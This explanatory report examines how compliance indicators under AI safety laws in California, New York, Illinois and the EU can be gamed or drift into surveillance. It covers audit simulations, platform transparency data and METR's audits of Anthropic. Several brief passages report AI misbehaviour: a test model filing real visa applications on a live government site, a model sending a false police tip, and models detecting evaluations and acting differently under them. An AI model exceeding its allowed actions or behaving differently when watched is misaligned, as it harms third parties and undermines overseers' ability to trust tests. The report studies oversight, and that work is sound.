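# Metric gaming and surveillance drift in compliance indicators for AI safety regulation

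## What compliance indicators count and which laws produce them

Governments have only recently begun to write laws for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most of these laws leave the technical work of managing risk to the companies that build the systems, but require them to describe that work, report certain accidents and sometimes let outsiders check it. Officials who want to know whether a company is complying can seldom look inside its systems. They rely on documents, which somebody has to reduce to numbers before a yearly report or a legislative hearing.

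A compliance indicator is a number people use to judge whether regulated firms obey a law or whether the law works, such as the count of audits completed in a year. Regulators of banks, hospitals, airlines and large online platforms have long used such indicators, but they barely exist yet in AI regulation. New York and Illinois have largely copied California's AI law, under which the state's first yearly count of AI incidents is not due until 2027.

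### Four kinds of count

Activity indicators count what firms or regulators do, such as audits or publishing safety plans. Event indicators count what happens, usually what goes wrong. Response indicators measure how an organisation answers requests, such as the share of researchers' data requests it grants. Outcome indicators measure the harm avoided, which is the purpose of the law.

Activities are the easiest to count, since an audit has a date and a signature, but they are only indirect evidence of safety. Harm avoided is the hardest, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. The problem is worse for AI laws aimed at catastrophes, because many years may pass without a disaster whether or not companies are careful, so the absence of one is weak evidence of care. Regulators therefore count activities, events and responses as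 proxies for harm avoided.

Suppose that a regulator in an invented country publishes these figures at the end of its year:

- Audits completed: 12
- Reportable incidents: 0
- Researcher access requests granted: 27 of 30

A reportable incident is an event that a company must report because it meets a law's definition. A researcher access request is an outside researcher's request for data or for access to a model. The invented report contains one activity indicator, one event indicator and one response indicator, but no outcome indicator. Even if all three figures are accurate, they may not be the good news most readers would take them for, because their meaning depends on who produced them and what choices those people made.

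### What the laws require as of December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

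The statute then turns these reports into an indicator by requiring the office, beginning "January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter", to produce a report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. This wording sets a start date but no deadline, so the first report could arrive well into 2027. The Attorney General must produce a separate report on the same timetable about warnings from employees who work on safety risks.

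New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), resemble California's but give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The state's own annual reports begin from 1 January 2028.

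Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent compliance audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, starting in 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws and lists no such duty for California or New York. A California State Assembly analysis describes a 2025 draft of SB 53 that required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature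 left that requirement out of the final act.

There is little binding law at the federal level. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that no general US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Rules on data breaches, and on cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, cover some cases. In October, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and an official began designing a process for this. The same month, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary incident practices.

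The European Union's AI Act is broader. It regulates "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is used for and not on how much computing power went into it. Providers must build these systems to log events automatically, monitor them after sale, and report serious incidents to national authorities. In July 2026 an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed much of this, and its recitals give late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities as the reasons. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

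The postponement applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). These sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the logging duties. The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73, and the application clause in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies that part of the Act from 2 August 2026. So the reporting duty seems to be in force already, while the rules that determine who must report are not. If so, a European count of high-risk incidents for 2026 would be at or near zero for purely legal reasons.

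Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's rough counterpart to frontier models, have no such reprieve. Latham & Watkins point to Article 55(1)(c), which requires these providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter containing that article has applied since August 2025.

| Law | Applies from | Time limit for an incident report | Yearly independent audit | Government's yearly incident report |
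|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | By 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 15 days, less for deaths and the gravest cases | No | None in Article 73 |
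| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Without undue delay | No | None in Article 55 |

None of these AI laws has yet produced a run of yearly figures, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, has. Since 2023 it has required the largest platforms and search engines to commission yearly independent audits, and it gives approved researchers a legal route to platform data. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, likens the Illinois audits to those under the DSA. The comparison is useful but limited, because a platform's handling of illegal posts leaves far more public traces than a developer's handling of an unreleased model.

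### How an event becomes a number

The zero in the invented report depends on how far each of the year's events got through a chain of eight steps: event, detection, classification, record, report, tally, publication, decision. The developer controls the first five steps almost alone, and officials control the rest.

**Event.** In October 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had ended up on a real government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site, and over May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. Even at this first step, the company's choices affect the eventual count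 of incidents, because it decides how many such tests to run and whether the model can reach the open internet. The amount of activity in which incidents could occur is called exposure, and a company with little of it may report few incidents without being any safer.

An incident can be counted only after somebody detects it. In another episode that Hoefer recounts, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If the reporting year had closed at the end of August, that year's figures would have omitted the tip without anyone being dishonest. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer cannot miss the deadline for an incident that nobody discovers.

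Outsiders can sometimes notice problems that a company misses, but this is much less likely when the company uses a model only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that products on the market generate signals through user complaints, press coverage and independent research, while internal systems generate none. Regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, let alone what has gone wrong with them. The Philadelphia case is a partial exception because the model's action reached an outside body, but the two-month delay suggests that such signals can be slow.

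**Classification.** The developer then decides whether the event fits the legal definition. SB 53's definition mostly requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe, with a separate category for models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The twenty unprocessed visa forms hurt nobody, so the episode would probably fall outside this definition. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 instead use the term "control incident" for cases where an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa episode looks a lot like a control incident. If so, it would be included in a federal count but not in California's.

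The European text leaves the company to make a different judgement, about whether its system caused the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. AI systems often act through other software and people's decisions, so a provider could doubt the link in good faith for some time. The draft guidance announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was meant to make such judgements more uniform, but it came out nearly two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

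An incident that staff discuss in a meeting but never write down cannot be counted. The federal practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what an agent did, but they are again voluntary. California's confidential summaries create some record of internal use, but the developer may replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" of its own choosing, whereas in New York the state office must agree to the change. Kwon and Casper add that California receives summaries, not the evaluation data behind them, and that SB 53 does not specify which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports.

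California's incident reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it qualifies. A developer can answer the last item only after deciding that the incident does qualify. The law does not require anyone to report doubtful cases that a company considered and rejected, so the state cannot tell how many there were.

All three state laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule once the state has designated one, and that rule need not require any report to the state. New York requires developers who take this route to send the state a copy, but the California and Illinois statutes contain no matching requirement. If such a federal rule is ever adopted, California's count could drop in a single year because developers had started sending their reports elsewhere.

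Incident counts depend partly on what officials choose to review. California's yearly report will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the last report. These will be fewer than the incidents that occurred, and possibly fewer than those reported. The office must review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public, so a report from the public enters the figures only if the office chooses to review it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Adding up the states' figures will also be risky, because a single event at a company that operates in all three states could appear in three anonymised reports, and readers couldn't identify the duplicates.

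**Publication.** The three states exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws, and their yearly reports must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a safeguard failed could help an attacker, but it means that nobody outside government can check the total by counting the incidents themselves. The statutes direct the yearly reports to the governor and legislators, so the public gets the figures second-hand.

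In the final step, someone makes a decision based on the number. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, so this step matters more than the modest size of the reports might suggest. A zero is unhelpful to legislators because they could equally well read it as proof that the law works, as proof that the danger was exaggerated and the law is unnecessary, or as a sign that companies may not be looking.

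Audits and access requests go through a similar chain, but different people make the choices. In Illinois, the developer selects and pays the auditor, and each completed audit adds one to the count whether or not it uncovers serious deviations.

### Gaming, theatre and drift

Most of the choices just described are legitimate, and a company can make them all honestly. Three terms describe what happens when the process goes wrong.

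Metric gaming means improving a reported number without improving what the number is meant to measure. For example, a developer's count of safety incidents falls to zero from one year to the next because it has started filing the same kind of event as "software faults."

Compliance theatre is activity that formally meets a requirement but yields little evidence about safety. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company has posted its safety plan on its website, then sign off without testing any of the safeguards in the plan.

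Surveillance drift occurs when organizations gradually start using records collected for safety compliance to monitor people. The phrase is a working label, close in meaning to the established term "function creep". For example, a company might log how its staff use an internal model so that it can reconstruct accidents, and a year later managers might use the same logs to see who works slowly.

Gaming and theatre often occur together. The invented report could contain both if its 12 audits were shallow and its zero came entirely from classification. Surveillance drift is a separate problem, since it can happen in a company that reports its figures honestly. The obvious remedy for gaming and theatre can also make surveillance drift worse. A regulator that suspects gaming will usually ask for fuller records, and each added detail about who used a system, when and for what makes those records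 more useful for watching the people in them.

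## How a reported number can improve while safety does not

Social scientists knew long before the first AI laws that official numbers tend to become unreliable when they are used for control. In the early 1970s, several central banks looked for a monetary quantity that moved steadily with inflation, so that they could control inflation by steering that quantity. In most cases the relationship broke down once the banks made the quantity a target, as Thomas and Uminsky recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020). In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart stated the general lesson that a stable pattern in the data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Both versions are called Goodhart's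 law.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics in the same decade. He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. That distortion goes beyond Goodhart's claim, which is only that the measure stops carrying information.

Thomas and Uminsky cite research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood on how English hospitals responded to targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said that this had happened to them. Some hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, which harmed patients whom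 the waiting-time figures did not count.

### Why large errors rise to the top

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple model to explain when a target does harm. In the model, M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, M is the measure and ξ is the error between them. For a compliance indicator, G could be how safe a developer's practices are and M its reported safety record. The error then includes luck, honest mistakes and any flattering choice about what to count. The model represents pressure as selection on M. A regulator selects on M when it rewards the firms with the best figures, and a company does so when it tries several ways of counting and keeps the one that looks best.

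A high score on the metric M can come from a high value of the goal G or from a large error. Which is more likely depends on how common very large errors are. If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that the top scorers are still good on average. The correlation between M and G among them weakens as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the error instead has a heavy tail, errors many times the usual size are uncommon but do occur. With a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed error, stricter selection on M first raises the average G of the selected cases, then lowers it until selecting on M does no better than picking at random.

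An invented example shows the same pattern. Suppose 100 developers have true safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. Ninety report their scores accurately. The other ten, who are as safe as the rest on average, use a definition that adds 20 points to their reported scores. A regulator that picks the 30 best reports gets these ten plus the 20 safest honest firms, with an average true score of about 7.6. A stricter regulator that picks the ten best reports gets only the inflated ones, whose average true score is 5. Reclassifying forty incidents as "software faults" is an error of this kind, because it is far larger than ordinary miscounting and unrelated to safety.

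Even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 can become counterproductive once someone selects more narrowly than about the top half, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough estimate for heavy-tailed errors. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%.

In the example, the stricter regulator did no worse than chance because the inflated reports came from average firms. If they had come from the ten least safe firms, it would have picked the worst developers in the group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the size of the error depends on the goal in this way, selection can make the goal worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence between error and goal more closely. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selection still pushes the goal up even though the correlation vanishes, a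 case the paper calls "benign". In its heavy-tailed example, where the largest errors occur with the lowest values of the goal, selection drives the goal to its minimum. Compliance figures are probably closer to the second case, because a company with little to hide gains little from a generous definition, but this is a guess because nobody has yet measured the errors in AI compliance figures.

### When effort moves to what gets counted

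A number can also be misleading when every unit in it is genuine. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does better with a weak reward, or even a flat salary, although a strong reward would produce more of the measured work.

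Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours a week to divide between documented checks and open-ended investigation of dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Each check takes four hours and the regulator counts it, while investigation produces nothing for the regulator to count. Let the safety benefit be 3√x + 4√y, where x is the hours spent on checks and y the hours spent on investigation. The square roots express diminishing returns, since the first hours of either activity find more problems than later ones.

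| Hours on checks | Hours on investigation | Checks reported | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 9 | 18 + 32 = 50 |
| 64 | 36 | 16 | 24 + 24 = 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 30 + 0 = 30 |

The top row is the best possible division of the team's time. If the company rewards each check, a team that also cares about safety will prefer the middle row once it values the reward at about 0.6 points of benefit per check. This shift raises the count by 78% and lowers the benefit by 4%. A team that cares only about the count ends up in the bottom row, with almost three times as many checks and 40% less safety.

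Verifying the count more carefully would not help, because an auditor who looked for the 25 checks would find all 25. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, a weaker reward, works only if the team has some reason of its own to do the unmeasured work. A developer without such a reason would respond to weak incentives by doing less of both the measured and the unmeasured work.

### A simulation of repeated audits

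Companies can also shape the report itself. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, built a small simulation to compare ways of doing this with ways of catching it. Each run has 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports. The reported quantity is a share between 0 and 1, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Before the run begins, the auditor commits to a plan for when to audit. The company then commits to a reporting rule, in most of the experiments knowing exactly which rounds the auditor will examine. Each round goes as follows:

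1. The true share moves up or down slightly at random.
2. The company reports a share p and the number of cases n behind it.
3. The auditor either examines the round or skips it.
4. In an audited round, the auditor compares the report with the true share and flags it if |reported − true| > ε + z√(p(1−p)/n).

The right-hand side of this rule is the largest gap the auditor will accept. ε is an extra tolerance that a regulator might allow, and Burnat and Davidson set it to zero. The square root is the usual estimate of how far a share measured on n cases differs from the true share by chance, and z = 1.96 widens that margin so that an honest report falls within it about 95% of the time.

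The company follows one of five dishonest rules, which the benchmark calls probes:

- Delay: it reports the value from two rounds earlier.
- Fixed bias: it adds 0.05, or five percentage points, to the true share.
- Choice of definition: it works out five estimates, each scattered at random around the truth, and reports the highest.
- Shrinking the sample: when the true share is below 0.40, it cuts the cases behind the report from 1,000 to 100 and adds five points.
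- Honesty only on audited rounds: it tells the truth when the auditor is looking and adds five points otherwise.

The choice of definition is perhaps the hardest of these to call dishonest, because each of the five estimates is defensible and unbiased. Picking the highest every time still inflated the audited reports by about 4.5 points on average, almost as much as the fixed bias did.

A company can exploit the acceptance rule by shrinking the sample. If the reported share is 0.5, the largest acceptable gap with 1,000 cases is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.031, so the auditor flags a misstatement of five percentage points. With 100 cases the limit is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 0.098, and the same misstatement passes. The allowance exists to protect honest companies from bad luck in small samples, but here the company sets its own allowance by choosing the sample size. Auditing all 12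 rounds would not change this, because the report would pass every time.

The simulated auditor catches the fixed bias at the first audit, whichever schedule it uses, but this does not correct the misstatements in the other rounds. With an audit every third round, eight of the 12 rounds go unexamined, and in each of them the report overstates the share by 0.05 for 1,000 people. Burnat and Davidson calculate the total "exposure" as 8 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 400 units. The simulated company keeps misreporting after the auditor catches it, which a real company might not dare to do.

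The effect of delay was harder to judge. The true share was as likely to rise as to fall, so old values made the company look better than it was about as often as they made it look worse. If the system were steadily getting worse, old values would always make the company look better than it was.

A strict auditor also flags honest companies. In a separate test with honest but noisy reports, the rule flagged between 16% and 20% of companies at least once in four audits. A standard correction for repeated testing, which raises z as the number of audits grows, cut this to between 4% and 6.5%. With audits every third round, it also raised the average time to catch the choice of definition from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

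### What three remedies catch

Burnat and Davidson tried three changes to the auditor's plan. With a minimum sample size, the auditor flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. With escalation, the auditor plans only two audits but examines every later round once an audit reveals a gap above 0.04. With a private random schedule, the auditor picks four rounds at random and does not tell the company which ones.

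| Company's behaviour | Minimum sample of 500 | Escalation | Private random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed five-point bias | Flagged at first audit | Flagged at first audit, then in every round | Flagged in all 30 runs |
| Sample cut to 100 | Flagged at first audit | More audits, but never flagged | Not tested, but the acceptance rule is unchanged |
| Honest only on audited rounds | Never flagged | Never flagged | Flagged in all 30 runs when the company guessed |

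In the worked case, the minimum sample size of 500 limits the acceptable gap to about 0.044, which is too small to hide five points. With a reported share of 0.5, any sample of 385 or more would have been enough. But the auditor also flags every honest company with fewer than 500 cases. That could easily include a developer with a narrow product, or one that has few incidents because it is careful. A real regulator would need more than the sample size to tell a small population from a selective sample.

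Escalation cut the exposure from a fixed bias to 200 units, compared with 400 under regular audits. With the shrunken sample, the auditor noticed the five-point gap, became suspicious and went on to audit eight rounds. Each of those reports passed the formal rule, so the extra audits produced no additional findings. A company that was honest only in audited rounds never triggered escalation, because it knew which two rounds would be audited. Its exposure rose to 500, more than under the regular schedule, because it was audited, and therefore honest, in fewer rounds.

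Keeping the audited rounds secret defeats that last strategy. A company that guesses four of the 12 rounds has a one in 495 chance of getting all four right, and in the simulation the auditor caught every company that guessed. However, secrecy does not help with samples, and most rounds go unexamined even after detection. Secrecy may also be difficult under the Illinois law from the previous section, because each developer hires its own auditor and will usually know when the audit takes place.

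The simulation has serious limits, most of which Burnat and Davidson state themselves. All the data are synthetic, and they chose several of the numbers, including the five-point bias and the tenfold cut in sample size, to make the mechanisms visible. The simulated auditor knows the true share exactly, which no real auditor does. The model has no profits or penalties, so it cannot show that any of these strategies would be profitable, and it provides no evidence of how often real firms use them. It does show, mostly through arithmetic, that a regulator with fixed public audit dates and no rule about sample size leaves two separate ways to misreport without detection.

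### Discretion in a real reporting system

The best evidence that companies have this kind of discretion comes from platform law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database each time they remove or restrict something. The largest platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals. Outsiders can compare the two sources because both describe the same activity.

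*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compares the statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database with the platforms' own transparency reports. It covers all 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days. X filed about 466,000 of them, but its own report listed 2.05 million actions over a partly overlapping period of 54 days. X also marked every statement as purely manual, although its report attributed 74% of its actions against accounts to automated systems. TikTok classified 45% of its removals as automated in its report and 95% in its statements.

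Some of these gaps result from unclear definitions. Facebook and Instagram reported that they removed most offending content automatically, yet neither marked a single decision in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that their parent company, Meta, may have counted the people who check the accuracy of its automated systems as human involvement. They disagree with that reading because no person takes part in the individual removal, but it is a plausible one for a company to adopt. The categories also overlap. A platform that removes a nude image can file it under pornography or under "scope of platform service", a broad category that also covers age limits and banned goods. A lower pornography count on one platform than on another may therefore reflect different content or different filing habits.

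The audit shows that platforms have room to game their figures, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Snapchat recorded several hundred notices from "trusted flaggers", an official status under the law, when no organisation held that status. It had apparently confused the status with its own internal programme of the same name. The database originally had no option for actions against whole accounts, so platforms filed many of these under "other". It is also unclear which of TikTok's two figures would be more flattering.

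Large discrepancies still appeared after the European Commission introduced common templates for the reports. The first reports to use them covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, repeated the comparison with these reports and found that some figures matched the database closely, such as Facebook's for actions on its own initiative, while others differed widely. Snapchat's database entries contained 1,755,538 actions in response to users' notices of illegal content, but its report contained 2,961. For YouTube's actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding advertisements, the report gave about 30 million and the database about 170,000. A standard template makes such gaps easier to find but doesn't ensure that different departments count in the same way.

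The new templates did bring one clear gain by requiring several measures of how well automated moderation works. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall, the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, of 0.15%. When nearly all content is harmless, a system can be highly accurate even if it misses almost all the rule-breaking items. If the Commission had asked only for accuracy, YouTube could have complied by reporting a true but nearly useless number.

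Two of the simulated strategies have rough counterparts in these records. Platforms choose among definitions, and some report late. In the second half of 2025, half of X's statements reached the database at least 30.9 days after the decision. Volkswagen is the famous example of another strategy, honesty only under audit. Its engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. US regulators learned of this in 2015. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, recalls the case and adds that an AI model may learn to do the same without any engineer intending it, since there is now direct evidence that advanced models can tell when someone is evaluating them.

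### Why a company would stop at the visible minimum

The audit simulation leaves out motives. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, adds some by modelling a vendor that sells an AI system to a customer, an organisation that then builds the system into its daily work. The vendor chooses how open the system will be to outside checks, for example through documentation and test access, and separately chooses how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer buys only if the openness reaches a fixed minimum, such as a procurement standard, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor's expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of harm and by the chance that somebody has usable evidence of it.

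Under these assumptions the vendor stops exactly at the minimum level of openness, because going further costs money, wins no extra sales and makes it more likely that evidence will turn up. The vendor reduces harm only while each extra effort saves more in expected penalties than it costs, so it stops early when evidence is scarce. A customer that cannot easily switch to another vendor monitors less, because evidence is of little use if it can neither leave nor credibly threaten to. The vendor then has even less to fear. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", meaning that the vendor meets the visible standard while doing less about harm than would be best for society.

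In the worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and the minimum openness is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Openness | Harm reduction | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch vendor, no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, strong independent audit | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 |

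A compliance indicator would normally record openness, which is the same in all three rows. A regulator who saw only that column would rate the three vendors as equal, although the chance of harm ranges from zero to more than one in three.

The zero should be read loosely, because Burnat and Davidson chose illustrative inputs instead of estimating them from data, and their model has a single vendor and no competition. In this example, an audit about 0.42 times as strong as the "strong" one would already eliminate harm. The result depends on the auditor getting evidence the vendor does not control. Burnat and Davidson note that a ceremonial audit adds almost nothing, and that a duty to report incidents helps only to the extent that usable reports reach the regulator. An audit that this report calls compliance theatre would raise the number of audits but leave the last column unchanged.

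Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model is a reason to limit rewards for a measured task, while Burnat and Davidson's incentive model is a reason to increase the vendor's exposure to penalties. The two are compatible because the penalties are for harm and the rewards are for an activity. Strong incentives are least risky when they are tied to something close to the real goal. Regulators of catastrophic AI risks can seldom observe anything that close, so they will have to expect some distortion.

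### Changing the measure while it is in use

If every measure decays under pressure, regulators could plan to replace it, as Gasser and his co-authors propose in their Issues in Science and Technology essay. They argue that the usual response, building a harder test whenever an old one fails, treats each failure as an isolated accident. They would rather have a standing body check whether measures still track the intended risks. Warning signs would include a sudden rush of top scores and reported gains with no matching real-world improvement. Every major evaluation framework would also carry a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. They want several measures side by side instead of a single score, and YouTube's accuracy and recall are a good argument for that.

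There is a strong case for regularly replacing tests that AI developers can train against. OpenAI found material from several public benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. Once test material gets into the training data, old and new scores are comparable only in a formal sense.

The case for replacing measures is weaker for yearly compliance counts, because a new measure breaks the series, a problem the essay leaves out. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) compared 1.58 billion moderation records from 2024 with the database's first months. The platforms' average use of the vague "scope of platform service" category had hardly changed, from 42.68% to 41.04%, but YouTube and Snapchat had cut their use of it considerably, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X had increased theirs. Tessa and colleagues could make this comparison only because the category still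 existed in the same form. If the Commission had split it up in early 2024, as would have been reasonable, use of the vague label might have fallen without any platform becoming more open.

AI incident counts will be more fragile than this. California's first report is due in 2027 at the earliest, and with one figure a year, a new definition in 2029 could end the series after only two comparable figures. Frequent revision would also let companies blame any awkward jump on the change in method.

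Publishing counts under both the old and new definitions for a time would make a change of definition less misleading. Suppose a state counts 40 incidents in 2028, then adopts a broader definition and counts 90 in 2029. Readers who see only those two figures will probably conclude that safety got much worse. If officials also report that the 2029 count under the old definition was 30, readers can see that the old kind of incident became less common and that the broader definition catches three times as many cases. Publishing both counts for a few more years would also help detect gaming. If the old count kept falling while the new one stayed level, companies might be moving events out of the old category. A real change in the mix of incidents could produce the same pattern, so officials would need to look at individual cases before accusing anyone.

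An overlap between old and new definitions means double work for companies and regulators, and it cannot repair an old series that was already badly distorted. A sensible compromise would be to keep a few basic counts fixed for many years, revise the more detailed measures around them, and announce each change of definition in advance. Companies need to know the definitions to follow them, but not which months or cases an auditor will examine, so regulators can vary the inspections as often as they like without breaking the series.

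Officials could avoid most of the problem by keeping a detailed record of each event, so that they could count earlier years again under any new definition. That would preserve comparability better than any period of overlap, but regulators or companies would have to keep these records for years, including information about the users and employees involved.

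## Counts of audits

The invented regulator's 12 completed audits could be 12 afternoons of reading company documents or 12 inspections lasting several months each. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published three assessments of the developer Anthropic that show how wide this range is.

The lightest audit was a document review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report on whether its models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of the text, but it redacted nothing and METR kept all its conclusions.

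In a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) described its pre-release assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access, but the assessment rested mainly on material the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

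The third was an inspection inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

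METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day as the November assessment. Both came out of the same engagement, so a regulator could count them as one audit or two. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes eight assessments of companies: four reviews of company reports, two tests before release and two three-week exercises in which staff tried to defeat a company's internal monitoring. Six of the eight concern Anthropic, so reporting only a national total of eight would make coverage of the industry look much broader than it was.

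A count of completed audits also omits their findings, so a regulator would record a critical audit exactly as it would record a favorable one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

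### Levels of assurance

One remedy is to publish how much confidence each audit can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for this purpose, though its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
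| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

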